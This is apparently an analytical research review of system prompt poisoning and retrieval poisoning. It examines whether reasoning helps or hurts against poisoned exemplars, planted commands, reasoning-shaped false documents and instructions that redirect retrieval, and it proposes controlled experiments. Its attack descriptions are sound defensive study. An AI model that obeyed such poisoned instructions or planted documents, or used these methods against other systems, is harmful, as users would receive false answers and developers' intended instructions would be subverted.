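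The exemplars also changed between the versions. In the earlier one, exemplars such as the decimal comparisons reached right answers by a bad method, so a model that spots the fallacy can drop the method and still match every answer in its system prompt. In the later version, the answers were wrong too. A model that checks them could treat them as mistakes or infer that the developer wants wrong answers. Training to obey the system prompt favours the second interpretation, and careful checking makes the pattern of wrong answers easier to detect.

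Reasoning could therefore protect a model from the earlier exemplars but make the later ones more damaging. Researchers could test this by giving the same model both kinds of exemplar, with and without reasoning.

### Gemini with thinking on and off

The later version includes half of that test. Developers can switch off Gemini-2.5-flash's built-in reasoning, which Google calls thinking. Comparing results with thinking on and off avoids most of the differences in size and training that complicate comparisons between models. The table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH problems with an explicit system prompt and separate questions. The last two columns are calculated from Guo and Cai's scores, with thinking as the aid.

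| System prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Uplift from thinking | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.6% | 93.2% | +3.6 points | – |
| Direct contradiction | 25.2% | 0.8% | −24.4 points | −38% |
| Exemplars with flawed reasoning | 41.0% | 1.8% | −39.2 points | −81% |

Thinking added 18 correct answers with a clean prompt but removed 196 with the flawed exemplars. The uplift from thinking fell by 28.0 points under direct contradiction and by 42.8 under the exemplars. The 95% margin of error on each change is less than 6 points, so chance can't explain either drop.

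These results are also much clearer than those from adding "Let's think step by step", probably because Gemini was already reasoning in those runs. Turning thinking off removes most of that reasoning, although the model can still write a few steps in its answer.

Switching thinking off would be a poor remedy. With thinking off, Gemini still lost 72% of its correct answers under direct contradiction and 54% under the exemplars. Even in the exemplar condition, it got only 41% of answers right, which is too few for a useful tutor. The comparison also covers only one model and one set of problems. Because a language model writes the poisoned text, a second set of exemplars might change the size of the gap between thinking on and thinking off.

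One possible reason for the gap is that following a poisoned prompt takes extra reasoning. A model that answers immediately may just solve the problem, as it did with many similar ones in training. With thinking on, it can refer back to the system prompt and work out how to satisfy it.

### Did GPT-3.5 resist?

Guo and Cai also argue that the attack depends on a model's reasoning ability, because GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy did not drop significantly. Part of this apparent resistance comes from how their tables report losses. For GPT-3.5 they give the percentage points lost, but for the other models they give the share of the clean score lost. GPT-3.5's fall from 25.8% to 12.2% on MATH appears as 13.6%, and Gemini's fall from 93.2% to 0.8% appears as 99.1%.

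The next table puts both models on the same scale, again with an explicit prompt and separate questions.

| Test and attack | GPT-3.5, clean | GPT-3.5, poisoned | Share of correct answers lost, GPT-3.5 | Share lost, Gemini with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, direct contradiction | 25.8% | 12.2% | 53% | 99% |
| MATH, wrong answers | 25.8% | 19.0% | 26% | 97% |
| MATH, flawed reasoning | 25.8% | 21.0% | 19% | 98% |
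| HumanEval, direct contradiction | 66.5% | 16.5% | 75% | 91% |
| HumanEval, wrong answers | 66.5% | 31.1% | 53% | 84% |
| HumanEval, flawed reasoning | 66.5% | 29.9% | 55% | 82% |

A model that loses three-quarters of its working programs is not resistant. On MATH, GPT-4o-mini lost 51% of its correct answers under direct contradiction, almost the same share as GPT-3.5, so the older model was not unusual among models without built-in reasoning.

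The exemplars affected GPT-3.5 less, especially in mathematics, where the drop under flawed reasoning is small enough to be chance. In continuing conversations, its MATH scores changed by at most 4.8 points in either direction, although direct contradiction with an explicit prompt still cut its HumanEval score from 62.8% to 20.1%. Two MATH scores that rose, one of them from 22.8% to 23.8%, are marked with a downward arrow in the tables, which slightly overstates the harm.

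Reasoning models still have larger losses in the corrected figures. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, lost about 97% of its correct MATH answers under each of the three attacks. But GPT-5-mini is better than GPT-3.5 at nearly everything, including following instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing Gemini with thinking switched on and off gives much better evidence.

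### When longer reasoning defeats the attack

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, on arithmetic and on problems from MATH, the collection that Guo and Cai later used. Each prompt began with an instruction to ignore any text inside a marked block. The adversary controlled only that block, which came before the problem, and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven.

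One attack gave the model many examples that ended with the adversary's preferred answer. These resemble poisoned exemplars, but reasoning weakened their effect instead of strengthening it. Adding examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, its success rate tended towards zero as the model spent more computation on reasoning. In a published example of o1's reasoning, the model identifies 42 as the answer that fits the pattern, then works out that it is wrong.

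Zaremba and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the adversary's chosen answer. Any other wrong answer counted as resistance, so a low success rate does not guarantee high accuracy. This matters most when the model reasons very little. With the smallest amounts of reasoning, the multiply-by-seven attack mostly failed, and its success rate rose with more reasoning before falling towards zero. The researchers believe the smallest amounts gave the model too little computation to follow the adversary's pattern.

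That early rise supports the idea that obeying corrupted text takes effort. Gemini's results could reflect the same effect without the later fall. The o1 models had an instruction to disregard the examples, so further reasoning could lead them back to it. Gemini's examples were in the system prompt, with no instruction to ignore them.

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can respond safely to adversarial text only if it can separate the parts of its input. There must also be a specification of what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts, and the model must know it and be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with applying the specification to unfamiliar cases. They compare the model to a judge and the specification to the law. An adversary who poisons a system prompt changes the law, and a more careful judge would then apply the bad law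 more consistently.

More reasoning helped less where the rules were vague. When the request was for possibly harmful information, an attacking program could often find a wording that did not clearly break the policy, and more reasoning made little difference. In another test, 40 people tried to get o1-preview to break content rules at five reasoning levels. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest, so most of the benefit came from the first and last increases.

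At every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. So a higher reasoning setting may improve average results, even though unusually long reasoning in a particular case can be a sign of trouble.

### Replication on open models

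OpenAI tested its own models and published few details of how it varied the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran a similar test on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, the software added "Wait" to keep it going, and when the model reached the limit, the software made it answer.

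Each prompt contained a main instruction and a block of data with an unrelated instruction hidden in it. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the largest. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a sentence in their prompts that told the model not to follow other instructions in the data. If they are right, removing that sentence should remove much of the benefit of longer reasoning.

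They found the reverse trend when they examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. If each token has at least a small probability p of being harmful, such as part of a secret key, the probability that a chain of L tokens contains at least one harmful token is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the hidden-instruction test, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. This is a concern for a company that shows users the model's reasoning if the prompt contains secrets. It matters less for a planted instruction, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the adversary usually wants to change the final answer.

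Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call outside software while reasoning. Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The calls were simulated, and the models had no built-in ability to make them, so this is only preliminary evidence about working agents.

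The position of the corrupted text also matters. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) compared adversarial text in the user's input with the same kind of text inserted into the model's reasoning. In the R1-Distill family, larger models resisted better when the text was in the input, but not when it was in their reasoning. The instruction hierarchy gives the user's input a lower rank but does not do the same for the model's own thoughts, so the model may have less reason to distrust them.

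### Cases where reasoning fails to help

Reasoning also gave no benefit in some experiments that left the trusted instruction unchanged. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on thinking made attacks on Qwen-Flash more successful in nearly all scenarios. It attributes this to reasoning improving the model's ability to complete complex planted tasks but not its ability to spot them.

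*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared groups of reasoning and non-reasoning models and found that which group was more vulnerable depended on the attack. General prompt injections succeeded 58.2% of the time against reasoning models and 67.4% against the others. For malicious web scripts, the rates were 4.4% and 33.1%. But attacks that add a suffix to the request succeeded more often against reasoning models, at 29.9% compared with 7.7%. The groups contain different models, so these gaps may partly reflect differences in safety training.

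Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising attacks, even when detection is its only task. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested had a worse detection score with thinking on, where the score penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The settings allowed only brief reasoning (up to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude, and low effort for GPT models), so longer reasoning might work better.

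*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar limit when four models judged sources of information. Whether thinking was on or off, the models treated sources with impossible statistics much like sources with valid statistics. Extra reasoning may help a model find a particular fault only if the model is already checking for it.

*SafeRBench* (2025) tested Qwen-3 models on openly harmful requests and found that thinking increased risk in the smallest models, reduced it in medium-sized ones and increased it again in the largest. These requests differ from planted instructions because the user asks for the harm directly, but the results are another reason to doubt that reasoning has one fixed effect on safety.

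### What the 2026 system cards add

Several 2026 system cards, the reports AI companies publish on their testing of new models, include results for prompt injection, and a few indicate whether the model was thinking. VentureBeat reports figures from the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic tested as a web-browsing agent. With thinking on and no added safeguards, 31.5% of injection attempts succeeded. Safeguards reduced this to 0.5%, and turning thinking off as well reduced it to zero across 129 test environments. That last difference is small, but it doesn't suggest that thinking helped.

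Comparisons can easily mix the effect of thinking with other effects, as with the results in an earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat's report on the February card, the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The interface gave the adversary many more places to hide instructions, so the difference between the two settings can't be attributed to thinking.

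Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's card for a wider test, in which the chance that an adversary succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This tenfold gap between leading models suggests that how developers train and protect a model matters a great deal, whatever reasoning contributes.

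TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found low failure rates for attacks sent directly through chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. These results concern adversaries who get text in front of a model whose developer's instructions are still sound, so a model could do very well on them and still obey a poisoned system prompt. OpenAI cautions in the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that caution applies here too.

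### Does a trusted instruction make the difference?

Reasoning may help when the model has a trusted instruction to check against, and fail when that instruction is the corrupted one. This would explain the main contrast in these results, where wrong examples in an untrusted block had less effect as o1 reasoned for longer, but wrong examples in the system prompt did more damage when Gemini's thinking was enabled.

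However, Guo and Cai's program adds the poisoned text to the end of the original system prompt without deleting anything, so Gemini could still read the developer's instruction to solve the problem. It had two conflicting instructions of the same rank and no rule for choosing between them. The o1 models had such a rule because their highest-ranking instruction specified which text to ignore. Reasoning can probably help a model follow a sound instruction only if that instruction outranks the corrupted text or at least identifies it.

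The same distinction helps explain the results of the earlier version of the study, which corrupted the system prompt but not the part that mattered most for the answer. Exemplars with right answers don't contradict the instruction to solve the problem, so a reasoning model can reject their method without disobeying any instruction.

Under direct contradiction, Gemini gave 122 fewer correct answers with thinking than without it. The reconciliation doesn't fully explain this drop, because thinking might be expected to make no difference when a model has nothing sound to check against. Reasoning seems to make a model better at carrying out whichever instruction it accepts, which would also account for the higher attack success on Qwen-Flash. Qwen-Flash had a trusted instruction but sometimes followed the planted one anyway, so having a trusted instruction doesn't guarantee that reasoning will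 help.

The main weakness of this account is that it compares different models. OpenAI varied reasoning with corrupted text in a marked block, and Guo and Cai varied it with corrupted text in the system prompt, but neither did both. A direct test would give Gemini the same MATH problems and the same wrong exemplars in three arrangements, each with thinking on and off:

| Where the exemplars are | What the clean part of the system prompt says about them | Expected effect of thinking on accuracy |
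|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing | Lower |
| Marked block in the user's message | Ignore the block | Higher |
| Marked block in the user's message | Nothing | Uncertain |

If reasoning lowered accuracy in the second arrangement too, the account would be wrong, and the difference between Gemini and o1 would have to come from the models themselves. The third arrangement would show whether the system prompt's higher rank is enough for reasoning to help, or whether the developer also has to warn the model about the text.

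## What happens to retrieval when the instructions that govern it are corrupted?

Guo and Cai claim in the abstract and introduction of *System Prompt Poisoning* that poisoning a system prompt significantly weakens retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but none of their experiments uses retrieval. The closest is the experiment for their fourth research question, which tested only chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, on DeepSeek-V3.

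The claim appears in the first version of the paper, from May 2025. Guo and Cai left it out of the abstract of the second version but restored the original text, including the claim, in the October 2025 version. Their tests on MATH and HumanEval did not use retrieved documents either.

The claim could still be true, but the CoT results are poor evidence for it. "Let's think step by step" adds no facts to the prompt, whereas a retrieved page of library opening hours gives the model information it doesn't have. That might make retrieval harder to defeat than a request for reasoning. But retrieval has several stages, and a corrupted instruction could interfere with any of them.

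### Four ways to get a wrong answer from true documents

In the basic pipeline described earlier, the retriever never reads the system prompt. Many applications are more elaborate. A language model may rewrite the question as a search query, and another may re-rank the results, both under the developer's instructions. If s now stands for all the governing instructions, the pipeline becomes:

r = W(s, q)

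D = S(s, r)

y = G(s, q, D)

Here W writes the search query r from the question q, S selects the passages D, and G generates the answer y. In the last step, instructions can affect both whether the model relies on the passages and what it tells the user.

The visitor in the earlier example asks when the town library closes on Saturdays. The collection holds a page of current opening hours, which gives four o'clock; a notice about holiday closures; and an archived page, which gives the one o'clock closing time from ten years ago. All three are accurate, but a corrupted instruction could still produce a wrong answer at each stage.

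| Stage | What the corrupted instruction does | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | Adds public holidays to searches about opening hours | The library is closed |
| Selecting passages | Ranks older documents above newer ones | One o'clock |
| Using the passages | Tells the model to rely on memory | A guess, perhaps five o'clock |
| Reporting the answer | Tells the model to change the times it gives | Any time except four o'clock |

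A developer who checked only the documents would find nothing wrong. The passages that reached the model are more informative. A faulty query or selection will probably leave out the page of current hours. If the page is among those passages, the model either ignored it or misreported it.

### How an instruction can redirect a search

Retrievers commonly rank documents by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

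cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If the software embeds an instruction together with the question, the instruction can change the ranking. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for opening hours and one for local history. The page of current hours is at (1, 0.1) and the archived page at (0.8, 0.6).

| Text used for the search | Embedding | Similarity to current hours | Similarity to archived page |
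|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | (1, 0) | 0.995 | 0.800 |
| The question with an instruction about local history | (1, 1) | 0.774 | 0.990 |

The instruction reverses the ranking although neither page has changed. If the retriever returns one passage, the model receives only the old closing time. If it returns both, the model can compare their dates and may still answer correctly.

A misdirected search can leave out the right page and also retrieve text that misleads the model. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that material can steer a model's decisions even when it provides no evidence for a different answer, sometimes against the evidence that should settle them. Methods for resisting irrelevant or misleading context only partly protected the models. The notice about holiday closures could therefore mislead the library's assistant even though the notice doesn't mention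 ordinary Saturdays.

### A shared template that changes what the retriever finds

*AIP*, short for "adversarial instructional prompt" (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), provides the most direct experimental evidence. An instructional prompt is a template, such as a request for affordable treatments, that people attach to their questions. People often copy these templates from public sites such as GitHub and Reddit. The adversary publishes a template that looks helpful, much as the adversary in Pham and Le's work shares a poisoned system prompt.

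The adversary also plants documents in the collection, five in these experiments. A program adjusts the template and the documents together so that the retriever finds the planted documents for questions about a chosen subject. In the medical example, the template contains a request for good value. A user who adds it to a question about a parasite infection gets a recommendation for the adversary's chosen drug, but questions about other diseases should get ordinary answers.

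Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the attack on collections of 12,800 medical entries, 65,141 entries about Amazon products and 84,459 about films. The system retrieved five passages for each question.

| Collection | Target questions: adversary's answer given | Other questions: correct before the attack | Other questions: correct under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 95.2% | 44.4% | 60.3% |
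| Products | 91.7% | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Films | 93.6% | 34.9% | 39.7% |

Four existing attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time on average. The new attack also left other answers more accurate, which gives people a reason to keep using the template. However, the earlier scores come from questions that contained only a keyword such as "cost-effective" and no template, so an honest template might have improved the answers just as much.

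When the researchers changed one word of the medical template at random, the attack's success rate fell from 95.2% to 83.3%, and with five changed words it was still 76.3%. With a single medical template, the attack succeeded every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and 81.0% of the time on Gemini. Nearly all the rates for that template are multiples of 1/21, so the researchers probably used about 21 questions. If so, the attack failed on only four questions with Gemini, too few to show that Gemini is safer than the others. All these models are old now, but a newer model would still receive the planted documents because the search happens before the model answers.

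Retrieving 20 passages instead of five raised accuracy on other questions from 66.7% to 90.5%, but the attack still succeeded on every target question. At least 15 of those 20 passages must have come from the original collection, so the attack did not succeed simply because planted documents displaced all the others. The planted documents and the template both describe the adversary's drug as a good-value treatment, so the template may influence the model's choice among the passages as well as the search.

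These results show that a governing instruction can redirect retrieval, but they don't show how much harm it could do in a collection of true documents. The attack always combined the template with planted documents. To separate their effects, the researchers would need to test an honest and an adversarial template, each with and without the planted documents. If the adversarial template lowered accuracy without them, the instruction alone would be responsible.

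Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, searching again with reworded questions and looking for documents that keep appearing. However, if the software attaches the same template to each reworded question, all the searches will share the template's bias. Comparing results with and without the template would show more directly whether it is steering the search.

### An instruction to disregard the documents

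An adversary could leave the search alone and tell the model to ignore the retrieved documents. *Targeting the Core* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) claims that a short instruction to disregard the document overrides retrieved context. But the study measured how often 1,134 attack prompts led to harmful output, so its results don't show whether models stopped using documents to answer ordinary questions.

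More recent work shows that models follow such instructions only in part. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established each model's own answer to a question by phrasing the question in several ways. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might answer that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars made them, and the absurd one is that a dance party did.

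In one task, the researchers told models to answer from memory and ignore the passage they were given. GPT-5.2 gave its answer from memory 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and 33.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction. Making the instruction's wording stronger or weaker changed the scores, but models still did worse with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones.

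This incomplete compliance could protect the library's visitor. Four o'clock is a plausible closing time, so the assistant might give it even when told to ignore the documents. But Sun and colleagues studied honest tasks, not attacks, and an instruction in the system prompt might have more influence. Incomplete compliance also causes problems for honest developers. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones.

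We can estimate what partial obedience would do to uplift, the accuracy that retrieval adds. Suppose a model obeys the instruction on a share c of questions, regardless of their difficulty, and the poisoned prompt has no other effect. Then:

U(s_p) = (1 − c) · U(s_t)

If retrieval raises accuracy from 40% to 90% under the clean prompt, the uplift is 50 points. If the model followed the corrupted instruction and answered from memory on 60% of questions, its accuracy would be 60%, and the uplift would fall to 20 points. Even if it followed the instruction on every question, accuracy would fall no lower than 40%, the same as without retrieval. The attack would therefore do the most damage on questions the model is least able to answer from memory, such as the opening hours of a small library, and almost none on questions it can easily answer, such as the capital of Hungary.

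Sun and colleagues also found that asking for a rationale, or repeating the passage, made models rely more on the context. CoT might therefore help retrieval under this attack. For example, asking the assistant to explain its answer might lead it to use the page of opening hours again. In their experiments, relying more on the context lowered accuracy when the task called for memory, but here the passage is correct and the corrupted instruction tells the model to ignore it. Nobody appears to have tested CoT and retrieval together with a poisoned system prompt.

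### Shifting the balance without mentioning documents

An instruction can change how much a model relies on documents without mentioning them. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital in different forms, including an ordinary question and a sentence beginning "Of course". Changing only the form greatly altered how often some models gave the remembered answer. The paper reports the largest change as 80 percentage points in the abstract and 95 in the body, where the example is Qwen3-14B.

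Irrelevant text also had large effects. When the researchers inserted about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same kind of text had the opposite effect on several newer models, making some Qwen3 models follow the statement less often by up to 28.2 percentage points and some Ministral-3 models by up to 38.8.

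Relying on memory was the better choice in these tests because the statement was false, but it is the worse choice when the world has changed since training. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model may remember Argentina as football's world champions, although Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A system prompt that pushed the model towards memory would then cause a wrong answer even though the retrieved passage was accurate, and checking the prompt for orders to ignore documents would not reveal the problem, because it would contain none.

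An adversary may not be able to do this reliably. Fouilhé and colleagues varied the question and the text around it, not the system prompt. The effects also differed between models, so a wording that leads one model to rely on memory might lead another to rely on the passage. An adversary who didn't know which model the application used would have trouble predicting the result.

### When the model finds the right answer and reports another

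Finally, the model may read the right page but give a different time. Guo and Cai's direct contradictions take this form. For example, they told a model to deny that code had vulnerabilities. Retrieval may offer little protection here because the model already has the information it needs.

When the instructions ask for a wrong answer, retrieving a correct passage may even make a wrong answer more likely, because an obedient model could use the passage to identify the answer to avoid. Two separate experiments in *Too Big to Fool* (2024) together suggest this. In one, models given a hint that contained the correct answer scored close to 100% on multiple-choice tests. In the other, the instructions asked for a wrong answer, and larger models generally followed them better, although the Gemma family was an exception.

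The multiple-choice test proposed earlier for direct contradictions could measure this. If a quiz offers four closing times for the library, a model told to answer incorrectly will score about 25% if it has no information about the hours. Given the page of opening hours, it can score 0%, so the uplift from retrieval would be −25 points. A model told only to ignore the page would stay near 25%, so this test could distinguish the two attacks.

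### The missing experiment

To test Guo and Cai's claim about RAG, researchers would need the four scores described earlier, one for each combination of clean or poisoned system prompt, with or without retrieval. They should collect these scores separately for knowledge questions, mathematics and code, because retrieval helps these tasks by different amounts. The poisoned prompts should include the direct contradictions and exemplars from the original study, and instructions aimed at each stage of the pipeline.

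Retrieval has to improve answers under the clean prompt, or the experiment can't show whether corrupted instructions reduce that improvement. The knowledge questions should therefore be about facts the model is unlikely to remember, such as recent events or an organisation's internal rules. For mathematics, the thinking traces that Arabzadeh and colleagues used would suit the experiment better than ordinary web pages. For code, the researchers could use documentation for a software library released after the model's training.

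Every document should be accurate, and the researchers should record the search query and the passages that reach the model. They should also repeat each poisoned run with the right passages placed directly in the prompt, bypassing the search. The results would then help to identify the stage at which the attack works:

| Corrupted stage | Accuracy with normal retrieval | Accuracy with the right passages supplied |
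|---|---|---|
| Query or selection | Low, because the right passages are often missing | Close to the clean level |
| Use of the passages | Between the levels for memory and for clean retrieval | About the same as with normal retrieval |
| Reporting | Possibly lower than without retrieval | As low, or lower |

The effect of the exemplars is harder to predict. If they mislead a model by supplying false content, an accurate passage might correct the error, as detailed steps corrected DeepSeek-V3's decimal comparisons. But if the model takes the wrong answers as a sign that the developer wants more of them, accurate passages should make little difference.

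A fair comparison also needs a harmless edit of the same length as the poisoned one, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that even text about plant cells can alter a model's behaviour. This control could follow the example of *Intuitive or Dependent?* (2023), which includes instructions that ask for an answer without telling the model whether to follow the context. Scorers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since a model that declines to give a closing time does less harm than one that invents it.

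The experiment may also need more questions than the original study used. With n independent questions in each cell, the 95% margin on a change in uplift is at most 1.96/√n, which is about 15 percentage points for HumanEval's 164 tasks and 9 for the 500 MATH problems. A test on HumanEval alone could therefore fail to detect the complete loss of a ten-point uplift. The results would support Guo and Cai's claim if retrieval's accuracy gain were smaller under the poisoned prompt than under the clean one by more than this margin.

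## What happens when the retrieved text itself carries false reasoning or instructions?

Suppose the library assistant has a sound system prompt, but someone plants a page in the town's collection to make the assistant say that the library closes at one o'clock on Saturdays instead of four. The page could command the assistant to answer "one o'clock", state the false time as fact, or argue for it by comparing several notices and concluding that the library must close at one.

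The command is an indirect prompt injection, while the false statement and the false argument are both knowledge poisoning. The instruction hierarchy, which ranks retrieved text below the system prompt, can help against the command but not against the false closing time, because the system prompt tells the assistant to take its facts from the documents. A model better trained to follow instructions may therefore resist injected commands and still repeat falsehoods.

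### Reaching the model and changing its answer

A planted document has no effect unless the retriever selects it. The model then has to accept it over the other passages and its own memory. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, express this as a product:

ASR = ASR_r × ASR_g

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of questions on which the model gives the adversary's answer. ASR_r is the share of planted documents that reach the model, and ASR_g is the share of those that produce the adversary's answer. If the false library page reaches the model for 90% of questions about closing times and changes the answer for half of those, the attack succeeds 45% of the time.

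Changing a document so that it misleads the model more often can make it less likely to be retrieved. Retrievers favour text that resembles the question, and an argument contains many sentences that don't. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the retriever selected 99% of documents that gave a false account of the facts, but only 89% of those written as reasoning. Once retrieved, a document written as reasoning therefore has to mislead the model about 11% more often to do the same damage overall.

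### Commands and arguments against a reasoning model

Song and colleagues tested several kinds of planted document on Qwen2.5-7B, a standard model, and on a Qwen model of the same size trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They used 100 questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of real Bing searches and 8.8 million passages, and gave the models five passages per question.

| Planted document | Reached the model | Success on the standard model | Success on the reasoning model |
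|---|---|---|---|
| False answer in one sentence | 99% | 32% | 24% |
| Simple command | 99% | 34% | 25% |
| Command to disregard the other passages | 95% | 65% | 32% |
| False account supporting the answer | 99% | 58% | 51% |
| Falsehood written as reasoning | 89% | 56% | 61% |

The command to disregard other passages was the most effective attack on the standard model, but its success rate halved on the reasoning model, a drop of 33 percentage points. If the samples are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

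The evidence that reasoning-shaped documents work better on reasoning models is much weaker. Their success rate rose by only five points on the reasoning model, well within the margin of error of about 14 points. Their ten-point lead over false accounts there is also within that margin. The experiment does show that these documents remained effective on a model that resisted most commands.

Song and colleagues suggest that the model treats such a document as its own earlier reasoning. This would fit the earlier finding that larger R1-Distill models resisted adversarial text better than smaller ones when it appeared in the user's input, but not when it appeared in their own reasoning. But the documents both copied the layout of the model's reasoning and supplied facts and arguments for the false answer, so either the layout or the content could have led the model to that answer. Presenting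 the same facts and arguments in ordinary prose would show whether the layout matters.

A person checking the collection would probably notice the forceful commands more easily than the false accounts or the reasoning-shaped documents. Three annotators rated the fluency of documents from ten successful attacks of each kind on a scale from 1 to 5. The commands averaged 1.2, while the other two kinds both averaged about 4.5.

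### A reasoning model that did not resist

In another test, DeepSeek-R1 did no better than DeepSeek-V3, a standard model that doesn't reason at length before answering. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 100 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches. Planted commands succeeded 94% of the time on each model, and planted falsehoods succeeded 69% of the time.

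The number of planted documents may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured retrieval with an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the system retrieves every planted passage and nothing else. Several attacks scored 1.00 on another dataset, where the system retrieved five passages per question, so the adversary must have planted five. On NQ, commands scored 0.91, so they made up between four and five of the five retrieved passages on average.

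DeepSeek-R1 therefore had little genuine text to compare with the commands. The attack in the earlier experiment, as formally defined, added only one document per question, which would leave four genuine passages. Reasoning may help a model reject a planted command only when the model also has reliable text to read, much as the o1 models could rely on a trusted instruction. Researchers could test this by giving the same reasoning model five passages and varying the number planted from one to five.

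Training also affects how often models follow planted commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed them 65% of the time, while the other nine models did so between 83% and 94% of the time. The 2026 system cards show that newer models resist commands better, but not whether they also reject false facts.

### One document, revised against its target

The strongest results for documents that imitate reasoning come from *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an attack that adapts to the target model. The attack plants one document per question, and a second language model revises it up to three times based on the target's answer and reasoning. The tests used 100 questions each from MS MARCO, NQ and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The table shows the attack's success rates on two large reasoning models.

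| Dataset | Qwen3, first draft | Qwen3, revised | GLM4.5, first draft | GLM4.5, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 40% | 71% | 29% | 59% |
| NQ | 34% | 74% | 21% | 52% |
| HotpotQA | 47% | 80% | 39% | 71% |

One of these figures, for GLM4.5 on MS MARCO, is doubtful. The paper reports that 92% of revised documents reached the model and that 56.5% of those succeeded, which multiplies to 52%, not 59%.

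The paper describes the harm as a loss of reasoning accuracy, but its tables report attack success. A minimum loss follows from the success rate, because a model that gives the adversary's false answer can't also be right. If A is the model's accuracy before the attack, then:

loss of accuracy ≥ A − (1 − ASR)

For example, if Qwen3 had answered 90% of the MS MARCO questions correctly before the attack, a success rate of 71% would mean its accuracy fell by at least 61 percentage points. The loss could be larger, because the planted document might also cause wrong answers that the adversary didn't choose. All three datasets test factual questions, so these results don't show how such documents would affect answers about mathematics or code.

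Revision improved both factors in the product. On MS MARCO, the share of documents that reached Qwen3 rose from 76% to 91%, and the share of those that changed its answer rose from 52.6% to 78.0%. The second increase is proportionally larger, so most of the gain came from making the documents more persuasive. The revisions relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, so hiding that reasoning might make the attack harder. Documents revised for one model usually worked less well on others.

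The advantage over other attacks is less certain. With the two smaller Qwen models from the 2025 experiment, the revised documents succeeded 72% of the time against the standard model and 74% against the reasoning model. False accounts succeeded 58% and 51% of the time, but nobody revised them in response to the model's answers. It is fairer to compare them with the first drafts of the revised documents, which succeeded 53% and 56% of the time and show no clear advantage. The scores for the older attacks match those in the 2025 paper exactly, so they are probably the same measurements and not a replication.

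### When correct documents compete with planted ones

Real collections often contain several passages that answer the same question. To examine the effect of this, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets and two expanded versions of each. For each targeted question, the expanded versions added five or thirty passages supporting the correct answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, followed by the share of the adversary's answers, for GPT-4o-mini on NQ.

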